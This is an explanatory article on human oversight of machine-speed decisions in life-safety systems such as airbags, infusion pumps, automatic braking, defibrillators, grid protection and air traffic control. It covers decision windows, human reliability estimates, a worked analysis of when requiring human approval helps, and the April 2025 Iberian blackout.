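# Explainability and human oversight of automated decisions made at machine speed in life-safety systems

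## What life-safety systems do and where people stand in their decisions

A life-safety system is one whose correct action prevents death or serious injury, or whose wrong action can cause it. Examples include airbags, drug pumps, reactor shutdown systems, aircraft collision warnings and the relays that protect power grids. These systems differ greatly in how much time they give people to review a decision. A side airbag must inflate almost at once because the gap between door and occupant is narrow. *Airbags*, Becky Mueller's overview for the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says this typically happens in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of the crash, which is too soon for anyone to approve it. In planned radiotherapy, by contrast, software calculates how to aim the beams at a tumour, and a bad plan could kill the patient, but the doctor can spend hours or days examining the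 plan and can send it back before the first treatment.

Most of the difficulty in overseeing automated decisions lies between these two cases, where a person has some time but perhaps not enough. The time available depends on the decision window, which runs from the first usable alert to the last moment when the protective action still works.

It helps to look separately at each safety function, a single protective action with a defined trigger, such as braking before a collision or shutting down a reactor. Many safety functions work by bringing the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A factory press can easily be brought to a safe state by cutting the power and letting the moving parts come to rest. An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state because it still has to reach a runway. The safe state also depends on how the equipment is being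 used. Stopping a drug pump protects a patient whose breathing is failing under an opioid painkiller, but stopping the same pump may be fatal if it is delivering a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure.

A safety function can fail by acting when there is no danger (a false activation) or by not acting when there is (a missed activation). When designers choose the trigger, they usually have to accept more of one kind of failure to get less of the other. According to Mueller, a front airbag will typically deploy for an unbelted occupant in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 miles per hour. For a belted occupant, most airbags have a threshold of about 16 miles per hour, because the belt alone is likely to give enough protection below that speed. A lower threshold is not automatically safer, because inflation carries its own risk. The American road safety regulator,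 NHTSA, estimates that front airbags saved 70,059 lives through 2019, and that their inflation in low-speed crashes caused more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008. Strictly speaking, those deaths did not result from false activations, because there had been a crash.

Because danger is rare, even a system that looks accurate can produce more false activations than correct ones. Suppose that danger is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and that the system catches 99 per cent of dangers but acts wrongly in one of every 1,000 harmless checks. In a million checks, it will catch 99 of 100 dangers and activate falsely about 1,000 times, or about ten times for every correct activation. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, say in joint guidance on AI in industrial control that operators need to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate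 of true ones.

### Sensing, judging, acting and reviewing

Every safety function runs through a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and people then review the result. Clemson University's guide to automotive electronics lists acceleration, wheel speed, brake pressure and seat occupancy sensors in a car's airbag system. A control unit takes about 10 milliseconds, according to the trade publication WardsAuto, to distinguish a severe collision from hard braking, a jumped kerb or a bump against a parked car. The system acts by firing the inflator.

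Human review of how airbags deploy takes years. Nearly 90 per cent of the deaths from airbags inflating in low-speed crashes occurred in vehicles manufactured before 1998, and most of the dead were passengers, mostly infants and children. American regulators responded by changing their rules to encourage less forceful airbags, which began with the 1998 models. They later required "advanced" airbags in all new passenger vehicles by the 2007 model year, which Mueller describes as deploying differently when weight sensors detect a small occupant or a child seat. Although no person took part in the sensing, judging or inflation in any of those crashes, people wrote the rule that governed the airbags and later changed it.

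### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe a person's place in this cycle in relation to a loop. For example, a pump that delivers an opioid after surgery could have a sensor for the patient's breathing and one safety function, which stops the drug when breathing becomes too slow.

If the pump sounds an alarm but keeps running until a nurse confirms the stop, the nurse is in the loop. The machine may not act until a person approves. If the pump stops by itself while the nurse watches and can restart it or change the dose, the nurse is on the loop, and restarting it would be an override, a person's act of cancelling or replacing what the machine is doing. If the pump stops and nobody can affect that particular stop, the nurse is out of the loop. Even then the hospital chose the breathing limit beforehand, and someone can go through the pump's log afterwards. (Legal definitions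 of oversight do not always follow these lines.)

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by how the person's answers can affect the result. It models the arrangement as an oracle machine, which in computability theory is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, the person) and continue with the reply. A question counts as a "real query" only if different replies open up different possible results, and the power to halt the machine does not count. With no real queries, the arrangement is "trivial monitoring", in which the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. With exactly one, whose reply becomes the output, it is "endpoint action". With more than one, it is "involved interaction", in which the work passes back and forth between person and machine.

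A route planner in a car can involve the driver to different degrees. It may offer one route to accept or reject, which is trivial monitoring, or several to choose from, which is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver shapes the plan throughout, including where and when to travel and how many stops to make. The format of the questions also matters in practice, because a driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but could not pick from a list of the more than one million possible combinations of answers.

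On this analysis, a nurse who can only approve or reject the pump's decision has no more influence over its content than a nurse with a stop button. That seems right, but it leaves out what happens when the nurse does nothing. If the pump needs approval to stop, it keeps delivering the opioid until the nurse responds, whereas a pump under supervision stops unless the nurse intervenes. For a patient who is barely breathing on a busy ward at night, that default may matter more than anything the nurse could have contributed to the decision.

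The formalism also leaves out time, since an oracle replies instantly. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people do not work like abstract oracles, and they list insufficient reaction time among the ways human oversight fails. This omission limits their conclusion that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. Such interaction is reasonable to want in route planning and radiotherapy planning, but it cannot apply to an airbag.

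Human oversight has to be described for each function of a car, because a driver can be in, on and out of the loop during a single journey. The driver is in the loop for route planning, since the planner, which normally runs on conventional search logic, waits for the driver to choose a route. Automatic emergency braking, which often relies on a learned model to recognise what is in the camera image, starts without permission, but in many cars the driver can override it by steering or pressing the accelerator, which puts the driver on the loop. The driver is out of the loop for the airbag, which uses conventional logic.

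### Levels of automation

Engineers have long tried to place whole systems on a single scale of automation. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

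The scale rightly treats approval and veto as neighbouring arrangements with different defaults, but it has only one dimension. Sheridan helped to fix this two decades later. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each of these to its own degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The radiotherapy software automates most of the analysis and leaves the decision to the doctor, while the airbag automates all four functions. Under the model, designers choose the degree primarily by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and then by the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences. Human performance comes first because automation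 changes the work that remains for people and can add new work of coordination.

Regulators still use single labels because they need categories. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorted machine learning applications into three levels. At Level 1, the system assists while the person decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions under the full oversight of a user who can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or no user involved (3B). In a later paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA added a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without any link to a decision. EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until August of that year, which extends the technical guidance to Level 3.

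These categories help determine how much evidence a manufacturer must supply, but they are less useful for finding out who decides. According to EASA, either the user or the system may make the decision at Level 2, so the level alone does not show whether the system needs approval before it acts.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between the models' predictions and observed behavior is frustrating. A level of automation is therefore best read as a description of a design, and is weak evidence of how a control-room crew will perform with that design.

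### Thresholds, rules and learned models

The logic a life-safety system uses is a separate question from where people stand in its decisions. The simplest logic is a fixed threshold, as in a relief valve that opens when pressure passes a set value. Programmed rules combine several conditions that an engineer has written down. A modern airbag, for example, applies rules that take account of the seat belt and the occupant's weight, instead of firing at one set deceleration whoever is in the seat.

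A learned model gets its behaviour from data. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. A camera system can learn to recognise pedestrians this way without anyone writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

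The term "AI" does not reliably distinguish these kinds of logic. CISA and ASD's ACSC classify ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning. Ladder logic is a way of programming industrial controllers that imitates relay circuits, and safety instrumented systems are separate equipment that shuts a plant down when it crosses a limit. EASA also counts logic-based and statistical methods as AI. Many products combine learned and programmed logic. For example, a braking system may use a learned model to detect the pedestrian and a programmed rule to decide when to brake.

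Life-safety systems acted at machine speed before they used machine learning. According to WardsAuto, the supplier Bosch began full-scale production of electronic airbag control units in December 1980, and purely mechanical safety valves are far older. Learned models can even be less suited to fast decisions, since CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control. Some modern controllers do run small pre-trained models locally, for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state.

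Learned models change how fully engineers can specify a machine's behaviour in advance. With programmed logic, engineers write a requirement, write code to meet it and check the code against the requirement. With a learned model, much of the specification is in the training data, so EASA wants developers to show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions the system will encounter.

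A model that no longer changes after training can give the same output for the same input every time and still surprise its makers, because they cannot test every scene it might encounter and must rely on it to generalise to new ones. Its accuracy can also decline when conditions change from those in the training data, for instance after a plant alters its production process. When the model makes an error, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Their complexity makes such models harder to verify than rule-based software.

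Regulators have responded with caution. In 2024 EASA said it would not at first accept learned components at the two highest design assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. It also said that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of high safety standards. Large language models can fabricate plausible answers, and their output usually has some randomness built in. CISA and ASD's ACSC say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

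### Explanation and transparency

Because learned models are hard to see into, people demand both explanations and transparency, and often confuse the two. An explanation gives the reason for an individual decision, for example that a car braked because its camera system classified an object ahead as a pedestrian. Transparency, as CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word, means openness about how the makers developed the system as a whole and how it operates. A manufacturer could publish every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to explain why the car braked on a particular occasion.

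Explanations also differ by audience. An operational explanation is for the person using or supervising the machine while it runs, such as a pilot or a nurse. It has to suit the task and arrive in time to be useful, which is why EASA includes "appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability.

An engineering explanation is for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want detail about how the system works internally and usually have far more time to study it. A driver cannot use an explanation of an airbag's decision in the milliseconds before it inflates, but an engineer revising the trigger rule can study the recording of the same crash for months.

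## How much time a person has to decide

A person can usefully approve a protective action only if the answer arrives before the action stops working. Engineers can check this with the decision window, W = t(last useful action) − t(alert) . Approval is feasible if a high percentile of human response times, plus the delay in carrying the alert to the person and the answer back to the machine, fits inside W. (If the delay varies too, the percentile has to be that of the total, because percentiles do not simply add.)

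In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a closely related quantity for power grids, the Last Time To Decide. It is the deadline minus the action's lead time, so a slower remedy leaves the operator less time to decide. If a power line will overheat in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 15 minutes to work, the operator must start it within 5 minutes.

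### Stopping a car at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s² and, for simplicity, reach full force at once. The stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 12.1 metres. Braking must therefore start within the first 12.9 metres, which the car covers in 0.93 seconds.

A driver who brakes after 1.2 seconds has only 8.3 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h. A driver who needs 2 seconds hits it before braking, because the car reaches it in 1.8 seconds. A machine that brakes after 0.2 seconds stops with about 10 metres to spare. Even braking after 1.0 second, only 0.07 seconds too late to stop in time, means an impact at 14 km/h.

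How late a person can usefully act also depends on the goal. The driver who brakes after 1.2 seconds is too late to avoid the collision, but the brakes still remove about 70 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. Braking can reduce injury if it starts within 1.8 seconds.

The average response time is the wrong test of whether a window is long enough, because many people take longer. Fambro, Fitzpatrick and Koppa (1997), in *Determination of Stopping Sight Distances*, measured how long drivers took to brake for an unexpected object. The mean was about 1.1 seconds and the 95th percentile about 2.0 seconds. A driver who took the mean time would meet a window of 1.2 seconds, but if response times follow a lognormal curve (one with a long tail of slow responses) that fits those two figures, about a third of drivers would miss it. More than half would miss the window of 0.93 seconds.

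The right percentile of response times depends on how often the safety function is allowed to fail. If human approval is the only protection and is allowed to fail once in 100 times, the window has to cover the 99th percentile, which is about 2.7 seconds on the same curve. Some people never respond, perhaps because they have left the room. If 3 per cent of alerts get no answer, no window is long enough to get answers to 99 per cent of them.

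Braking is a favourable case for human response time because drivers have practised it thousands of times. A person approving a machine's proposal must first read and judge it. Regaining control of an automated car also generally takes longer than pressing a brake pedal.

### From milliseconds to hours

The table below compares the decision windows for common safety functions with what people can do. Where a window is hard to state, the table gives the time in which the equipment must act, a rough guide to how quickly the danger develops. The equipment times come from Mueller's airbag overview, the European Union's Demand Connection Code (2016), the American nuclear regulator's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors (NUREG-1431), UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011) and the German reactor protection standard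 KTA 3501.

The figures for the fastest human responses come from *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods and colleagues, 2015), a study in which 1,469 people pressed a button as soon as they saw a signal. The figures for control rooms are estimates from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983, NUREG/CR-1278), usually called the THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) handbook, and from *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body.

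| Safety function | Time scale | Human response | Usual logic | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side airbag | 10–20 milliseconds into the crash | 0.21 s on average to press a button at an awaited signal | Conventional | Mueller; Woods and colleagues |
| Grid relay that sheds load | At most 150 milliseconds after frequency crosses the limit | As above | Conventional | Demand Connection Code; Woods and colleagues |
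| Reactor shutdown | Control rods drop in about 2.2 s | No credit for a diagnosis in the first minute | Conventional | NUREG-1431; Swain and Guttmann |
| Automatic emergency braking | Warning at least 0.8 s before braking, if the system can anticipate the collision in time | 1.1 s on average, 2.0 s at the 95th percentile | Often learned detection with a programmed braking rule | UN Regulation No. 152; Fambro and colleagues |
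| Aircraft collision advisory | 15–35 s before closest approach | 5 s, a design assumption | Conventional | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Process alarm | 10 minutes or more | Assumed to fail 1 time in 10 | Conventional | CCPS |
| Later nuclear operator actions | 30 minutes or more | Estimated to fail in diagnosis 1 time in 1,000 | Conventional alarms and displays | KTA 3501; Swain and Guttmann |

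Pilots can take part in a decision that lasts only a few seconds because the collision avoidance system leaves them almost nothing to diagnose. It gives an instruction to climb or descend, and they have trained to follow it. If the advisory comes 15 seconds before closest approach and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the aircraft still has 10 seconds to move. The 5 seconds is a design assumption, and some pilots may take longer.

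Nuclear plants are designed so that conventional logic drops the control rods and automatic systems handle the early stages of an accident. Under the German standard, the plant must not depend on manual protective action during the first 30 minutes. Railway controllers work on a similar timescale. According to Mussi and colleagues, controllers have minutes to respond to an accident or technical failure, and from minutes to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

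### Estimating failure from the time available

When people have minutes to decide, the difficulty is often working out what has gone wrong. Swain and Guttmann's human reliability curves give the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after its first compelling signal. Analysts use the curves' cautious screening values to identify which human actions matter most, and the nominal values for a closer estimate.

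| Minutes after the signal | Screening value | Nominal value | Uncertainty range of the nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not given |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |

The curves cover only diagnosis, so an analyst has to subtract the time needed to act from the total time available. If a crew has 25 minutes before reactor core damage and needs 5 minutes to open the right valves, 20 minutes remain for diagnosis, and the nominal probability of failure is 0.01. A second abnormal event soon after the first shifts the curve by about ten minutes, which raises the probability at 20 minutes to 0.1.

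These values look more precise than they are. Swain and Guttmann relied on specialists' judgement because accidents were rare and simulator data were scarce. The uncertainty range at 30 minutes spans a factor of 100. The value of 1.0 at one minute is a cautious assumption, not a measurement. The curves also describe trained crews in nuclear control rooms of the early 1980s. THERP breaks a task into elements and combines their error probabilities in an event tree. Engineers like this approach, but it treats human work as rather mechanical.

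Process industries use a simpler convention. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers list the independent barriers between a fault and an accident and assign each a probability of failing when needed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) assigns an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1 if the operator has at least 10 minutes and the action is simple, well documented and clearly indicated. If a fault would otherwise cause an accident once in 10 years, a response that meets these conditions reduces that to once in 100 years. For a simple action with 40 minutes available, CCPS allows a failure probability of 0.01.

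The two methods agree at 10 minutes, but this is weak confirmation because both depend heavily on judgement. At 40 minutes, the CCPS failure probability is at least ten times that of the nominal THERP curve. CCPS credit also has conditions unrelated to time. For example, an alarm that uses the same sensor as the failed controller should get no credit, because the operator may never receive it.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

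The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that a manual remedy can be too slow when operators have only seconds to act. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the failure disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. The controls were conventional: protection relays, generator controllers and equipment that operators switched by hand.

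ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published the main official account, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, which included regulators. The panel found no single root cause. The immediate problem was excessive voltage, which spread as generators disconnected to avoid damage. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, so the voltage rose further when they disconnected.

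The trouble began half an hour earlier with two episodes in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid, at 12:03 and 12:19. Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but those measures also pushed voltages up. The final sequence was much faster:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise across the Spanish grid |
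| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the system collapses |

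How long operators had depends on which event counts as the alert. They had about 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism, or about 79 counting from the start of the steep voltage rise. Both figures are upper limits, because any useful action had to come before synchronism was lost. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, reports that Spanish voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation under the European incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

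Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but in Spain they had to do this manually. They had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations because the voltage was too low. They began reconnecting them after 12:22, and ENTSO-E found that this helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. At that point about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in service, and operators could not connect the rest in the one minute they had left.

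A second remedy, starting a gas plant, was far too slow. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, reports that the control room chose a plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage after the oscillations. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, so operators would have had to order it by 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation, to have it running by 12:32.

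Automation did not prevent the grid's collapse either. An automatic response can be fast enough and still be wrong for the danger. Relays disconnected pumps and then customers as the frequency fell, and Power Magazine reports that these defences worked as designed. But engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting demand raises the voltage, and according to Red Eléctrica this spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. The relays that separated Spain from France did keep the collapse from spreading.

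Some of the automatic equipment was also slow by design. The Energy Policy Research Group at Cambridge (EPRG, 2026) points out that tap-changing transformers, which adjust voltage in steps, have delays and dead zones to prevent unnecessary operation.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, reports that other countries already use it. France has automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this general type. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. EPRI warns that such schemes need careful design to avoid excessive switching. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the Spanish cascade, but they do not establish that automatic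 reactors alone would have been enough.

### Buying time with earlier warnings

A window is often short partly because the alert comes late, so prediction can lengthen it. If the car in the earlier example detects the danger at 50 metres instead of 25, the window grows from 0.93 to 2.7 seconds, which is enough for the 95th percentile driver.

An earlier warning depends on a less certain prediction. Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian who may step off the pavement. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 2.5 metres while the car travels 25 metres, and 5 metres while it travels 50. The earlier warning therefore has to consider people twice as far from the car's path, most of whom will never enter it. If one in 500 of them does, a system that warns about all of them gives 499 false alarms for every correct one.

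Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, describe a trade-off between early and accurate warnings in a car that alerts a driver who has failed to brake. The chance that the warning prevents an accident is the product of three probabilities: that the computer detects the danger, that it detects that the driver is not braking, and that the driver acts on the warning. An earlier warning should make the driver more likely to act by allowing more time, but the computer then has less information, so more of its warnings will be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could reduce false warnings by assessing the situation as late as possible, which leaves the driver less time to react.

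False warnings can also make drivers distrust the system. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.9, the warning prevents 84 per cent of accidents. If distrust reduces the probability that the driver responds from 0.9 to 0.6, the warning prevents only 56 per cent, even though the computer detects danger as well as before.

Prediction is most valuable when the early response is easy to reverse and does little harm if it proves unnecessary. A car can prepare its brakes without slowing down, and a grid operator can start a power plant that may not be needed. Mussi and colleagues write that grid operators choose preventive action when they can foresee a problem, when the lead time is critical or when the risk is high.

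In Spain, the first significant voltage variations came at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse and early enough to start the gas plant. Red Eléctrica and EPRI disagree about whether they were a usable alert. Red Eléctrica maintains that even at noon there was no way to predict what followed, and that the small oscillation at 10:30 moved the voltage by less than 1 per cent. EPRI counters that excessive voltage at around that time had already disconnected some customers, and that grid operators elsewhere would typically have taken the precaution of starting fast hydroelectric units. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Red Eléctrica was defending its own conduct and the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review.

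Spain had also had voltage problems before without a blackout, so an operator who treated every such sign as an emergency would have started many plants unnecessarily. That would have cost money, but far less than a national blackout, and the panel recommended new indicators of a weakened grid. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that such indicators help only if operators can act fast enough before the next incident.

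Operators also need to feel free to act. EPRI reviewed recorded calls between control rooms in which transmission operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south. The operators said the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, made it harder to bring more of that generation into service.

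## Human approval before the machine acts

When there is enough time, designers can make a machine wait for a person's approval before it acts. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve medical AI output before anyone acts on it.

An approval rule must state who approves an action, what that person sees, and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and the operator misses one request in ten but judges the rest correctly. If the machine waits for approval, it takes no wrong actions but fails to take 90 right ones. If it goes ahead after 30 seconds without an answer, it takes all 900 right actions and 10 wrong ones.

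If the machine acts when a person does not answer its request, that person has only a veto, however the button is labelled, and has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. An unanswered request can be passed to a colleague without this effect, as long as the machine still waits for approval.

The value of a person's approval depends on what they can see. A nurse at a distant desk who sees only the question "Stop infusion?" can do little except agree, whereas a nurse at the bedside can also look at the patient's breathing.

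### The argument for approval

The case for human approval depends on four premises: the person knows something relevant that the machine does not, the person can use that knowledge to detect the machine's errors, there is enough time to do so, and the delay causes less harm than the review prevents.

Approval reduces the expected harm per proposal if

e × d × H > (1 − e) × r × M + C

where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the share of wrong proposals that the person stops, and H is the harm a wrong action does. On the other side, r is the share of right proposals that the person rejects or leaves unanswered, M is the harm of not acting when action was needed, and C is the average harm from the delay.

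The four premises leave out r, the share of right proposals that the person blocks, which can determine whether approval helps or harms. Suppose the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the person stops 60 per cent of its errors, delay does no harm, and a wrong action does as much harm as a missed one. Approval then does more harm than good once r exceeds about 3 per cent. Staying below that limit is difficult. According to a 2026 review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

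### The button on a defibrillator

Manufacturers sell automated external defibrillators with and without an approval step, which makes the devices an unusually clean test of human approval. Both types analyse the heart's rhythm, normally with conventional signal processing, and determine whether a shock might correct it. A semi-automatic model then requires the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic model delivers it by itself.

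Semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators both decide whether a shock is needed, according to St John, a first aid and ambulance charity in New Zealand. The shock button on a semi-automatic model gives people time to stand back and lets the rescuer choose the moment. If nobody presses it, the patient gets no shock. The minimum specification in Resuscitation Council UK's *Public access defibrillators* (2026) requires the device to discharge the unused charge safely.

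An untrained rescuer can check who is touching the patient but not whether the defibrillator's diagnosis is correct. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018) describe a 47-year-old man whose defibrillator mistook electrical activity from the upper chambers of his heart for a rhythm that needed a shock, and shocked him. Only someone able to read an electrocardiogram could have caught that error.

Two teams compared the types of defibrillator on manikins. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 first-year medical students before and after a 15-minute lecture. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, randomised 176 laypeople and added a bystander who held the victim's arm. They could analyse 150 of the attempts.

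| Measure | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to shock, no instruction | 77.5 s | 85.2 s | Beckers and colleagues |
| Mean time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 s | 59.6 s | Beckers and colleagues |
| Delivered a shock safely, no instruction | 92.4% | 95.8% | Beckers and colleagues |
| Delivered a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% | Beckers and colleagues |
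| Rescuer and bystander both clear of the victim | 18% | 34% | Hosmans and colleagues |

The bystander result is a problem for the argument for approval, because it shows that people may not use the knowledge and authority they have. Rescuers with a button could see the bystander's hand on the victim and could wait as long as they liked, but in 77 per cent of those attempts the bystander was still touching the victim when the shock came.

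Neither experiment isolates the effect of the shock button, however. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic model did better partly because it gave extra spoken instructions, which a manufacturer could add to either type. The automatic model also confused three students in the other experiment, who looked for a shock button after the lecture, pressed the wrong control and turned the device off.

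Evidence from real emergencies is consistent with the manikin studies. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014, in which defibrillators advised a shock 1,091 times. The advice was wrong 44 times, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm. In 59 cases no shock followed the advice. The operator failed to deliver it in 33 of these, someone had removed the device in 17, the operator switched it off in eight, and there was another reason in one.

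In the inequality, e is about 4 per cent and H is usually small, while r is at least 3 per cent if nearly all of those 33 shocks were needed. M is large because, according to Resuscitation Council UK, each minute's delay takes away 10 per cent of the chance of survival, so a patient who has to wait two minutes for the next analysis loses about a fifth of that chance. The automatic model adds 8 seconds, which reduces the chance by only a little over 1 per cent.

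Protecting bystanders is the best remaining reason for the shock button, but Koster and colleagues called injury to rescuers from defibrillation "extremely rare" in the 2010 European resuscitation guidelines. Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic devices may prevent most of the errors they found. That is probably too optimistic, because 28 of the 44 wrong pieces of advice came from how people used the device, which automatic delivery would not correct. On balance, the evidence modestly favours fully automatic devices for untrained rescuers.

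### Advice that comes minutes ahead

Requiring human approval is easier to defend in air traffic control. Conflict detection software projects aircraft paths several minutes ahead, usually with conventional trajectory calculations, and warns the controller if two aircraft will pass too close to each other. Some versions also suggest a turn or a change of altitude. The controller approves a suggestion by giving the pilot the instruction. If the controller says nothing, both aircraft continue as before.

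Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and must pass at least 5 nautical miles apart. If one of them turns through an angle θ when each still has a distance d to fly to the meeting point, they will miss each other by 2d sin(θ/2). Eight minutes before they would meet, a turn of about 4.5 degrees is enough. If the controller spends two minutes considering the advice, the aircraft must turn 6 degrees, which is hardly worse. Two minutes before they would meet, it must turn 18 degrees.

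A delay therefore does little harm at first, and the controller may have information that the software lacks, such as a pilot's recent request to avoid a storm on the suggested path. All four premises are plausible here until the last minute, when pilots have to rely on their collision avoidance system instead.

Power grids and railways also leave time for approval, at least in ordinary operation. Mussi and colleagues describe proposed machine-learning assistants for managing grid congestion, rescheduling trains and dividing airspace into sectors. For airspace, the software would show possible sector boundaries on a map, and a supervisor could ask for reasons and adjust the plan. At a higher level of automation, which they call "management by consent", the AI carries out its plan once a person approves.

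Grid operators have a better way to check a machine's recommendation than rescuers with defibrillators do. They already test their own remedies in a simulator before reconnecting lines, changing the output of power plants or using batteries, and they could test an automated assistant's proposal the same way.

A simulation can show that a proposal is safe, but it cannot easily show that the proposal is the best one, because the number of possible actions grows with the size of the grid. The simulation will also repeat the assistant's mistake if both rely on the same faulty measurement or forecast.

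In the joint arrangement that Mussi and colleagues describe, railway controllers check the AI's alternatives against operational priorities and circumstances that nobody has entered into the software. In a more automated arrangement, the software reschedules trains by itself and supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds.

Mussi and colleagues call a human-in-the-loop design essential in these industries, but say it is still an open question how far oversight is feasible. Their cases come from a workshop with network operators and describe what such tools should do. The cases are good evidence that controllers have knowledge worth using, but they do not measure how many bad proposals a controller would catch.

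### What an approver needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for a person to effectively reduce the risks of an AI system. The conditions apply to oversight in general, but approval can become empty when any one of them is not met.

- **Causal power** means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A malfunctioning stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a form that the organisation ignores by default.
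- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control** means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Someone too tired or bored to keep paying attention lacks it.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. An approver who cares only about clearing the queue does not meet this condition.

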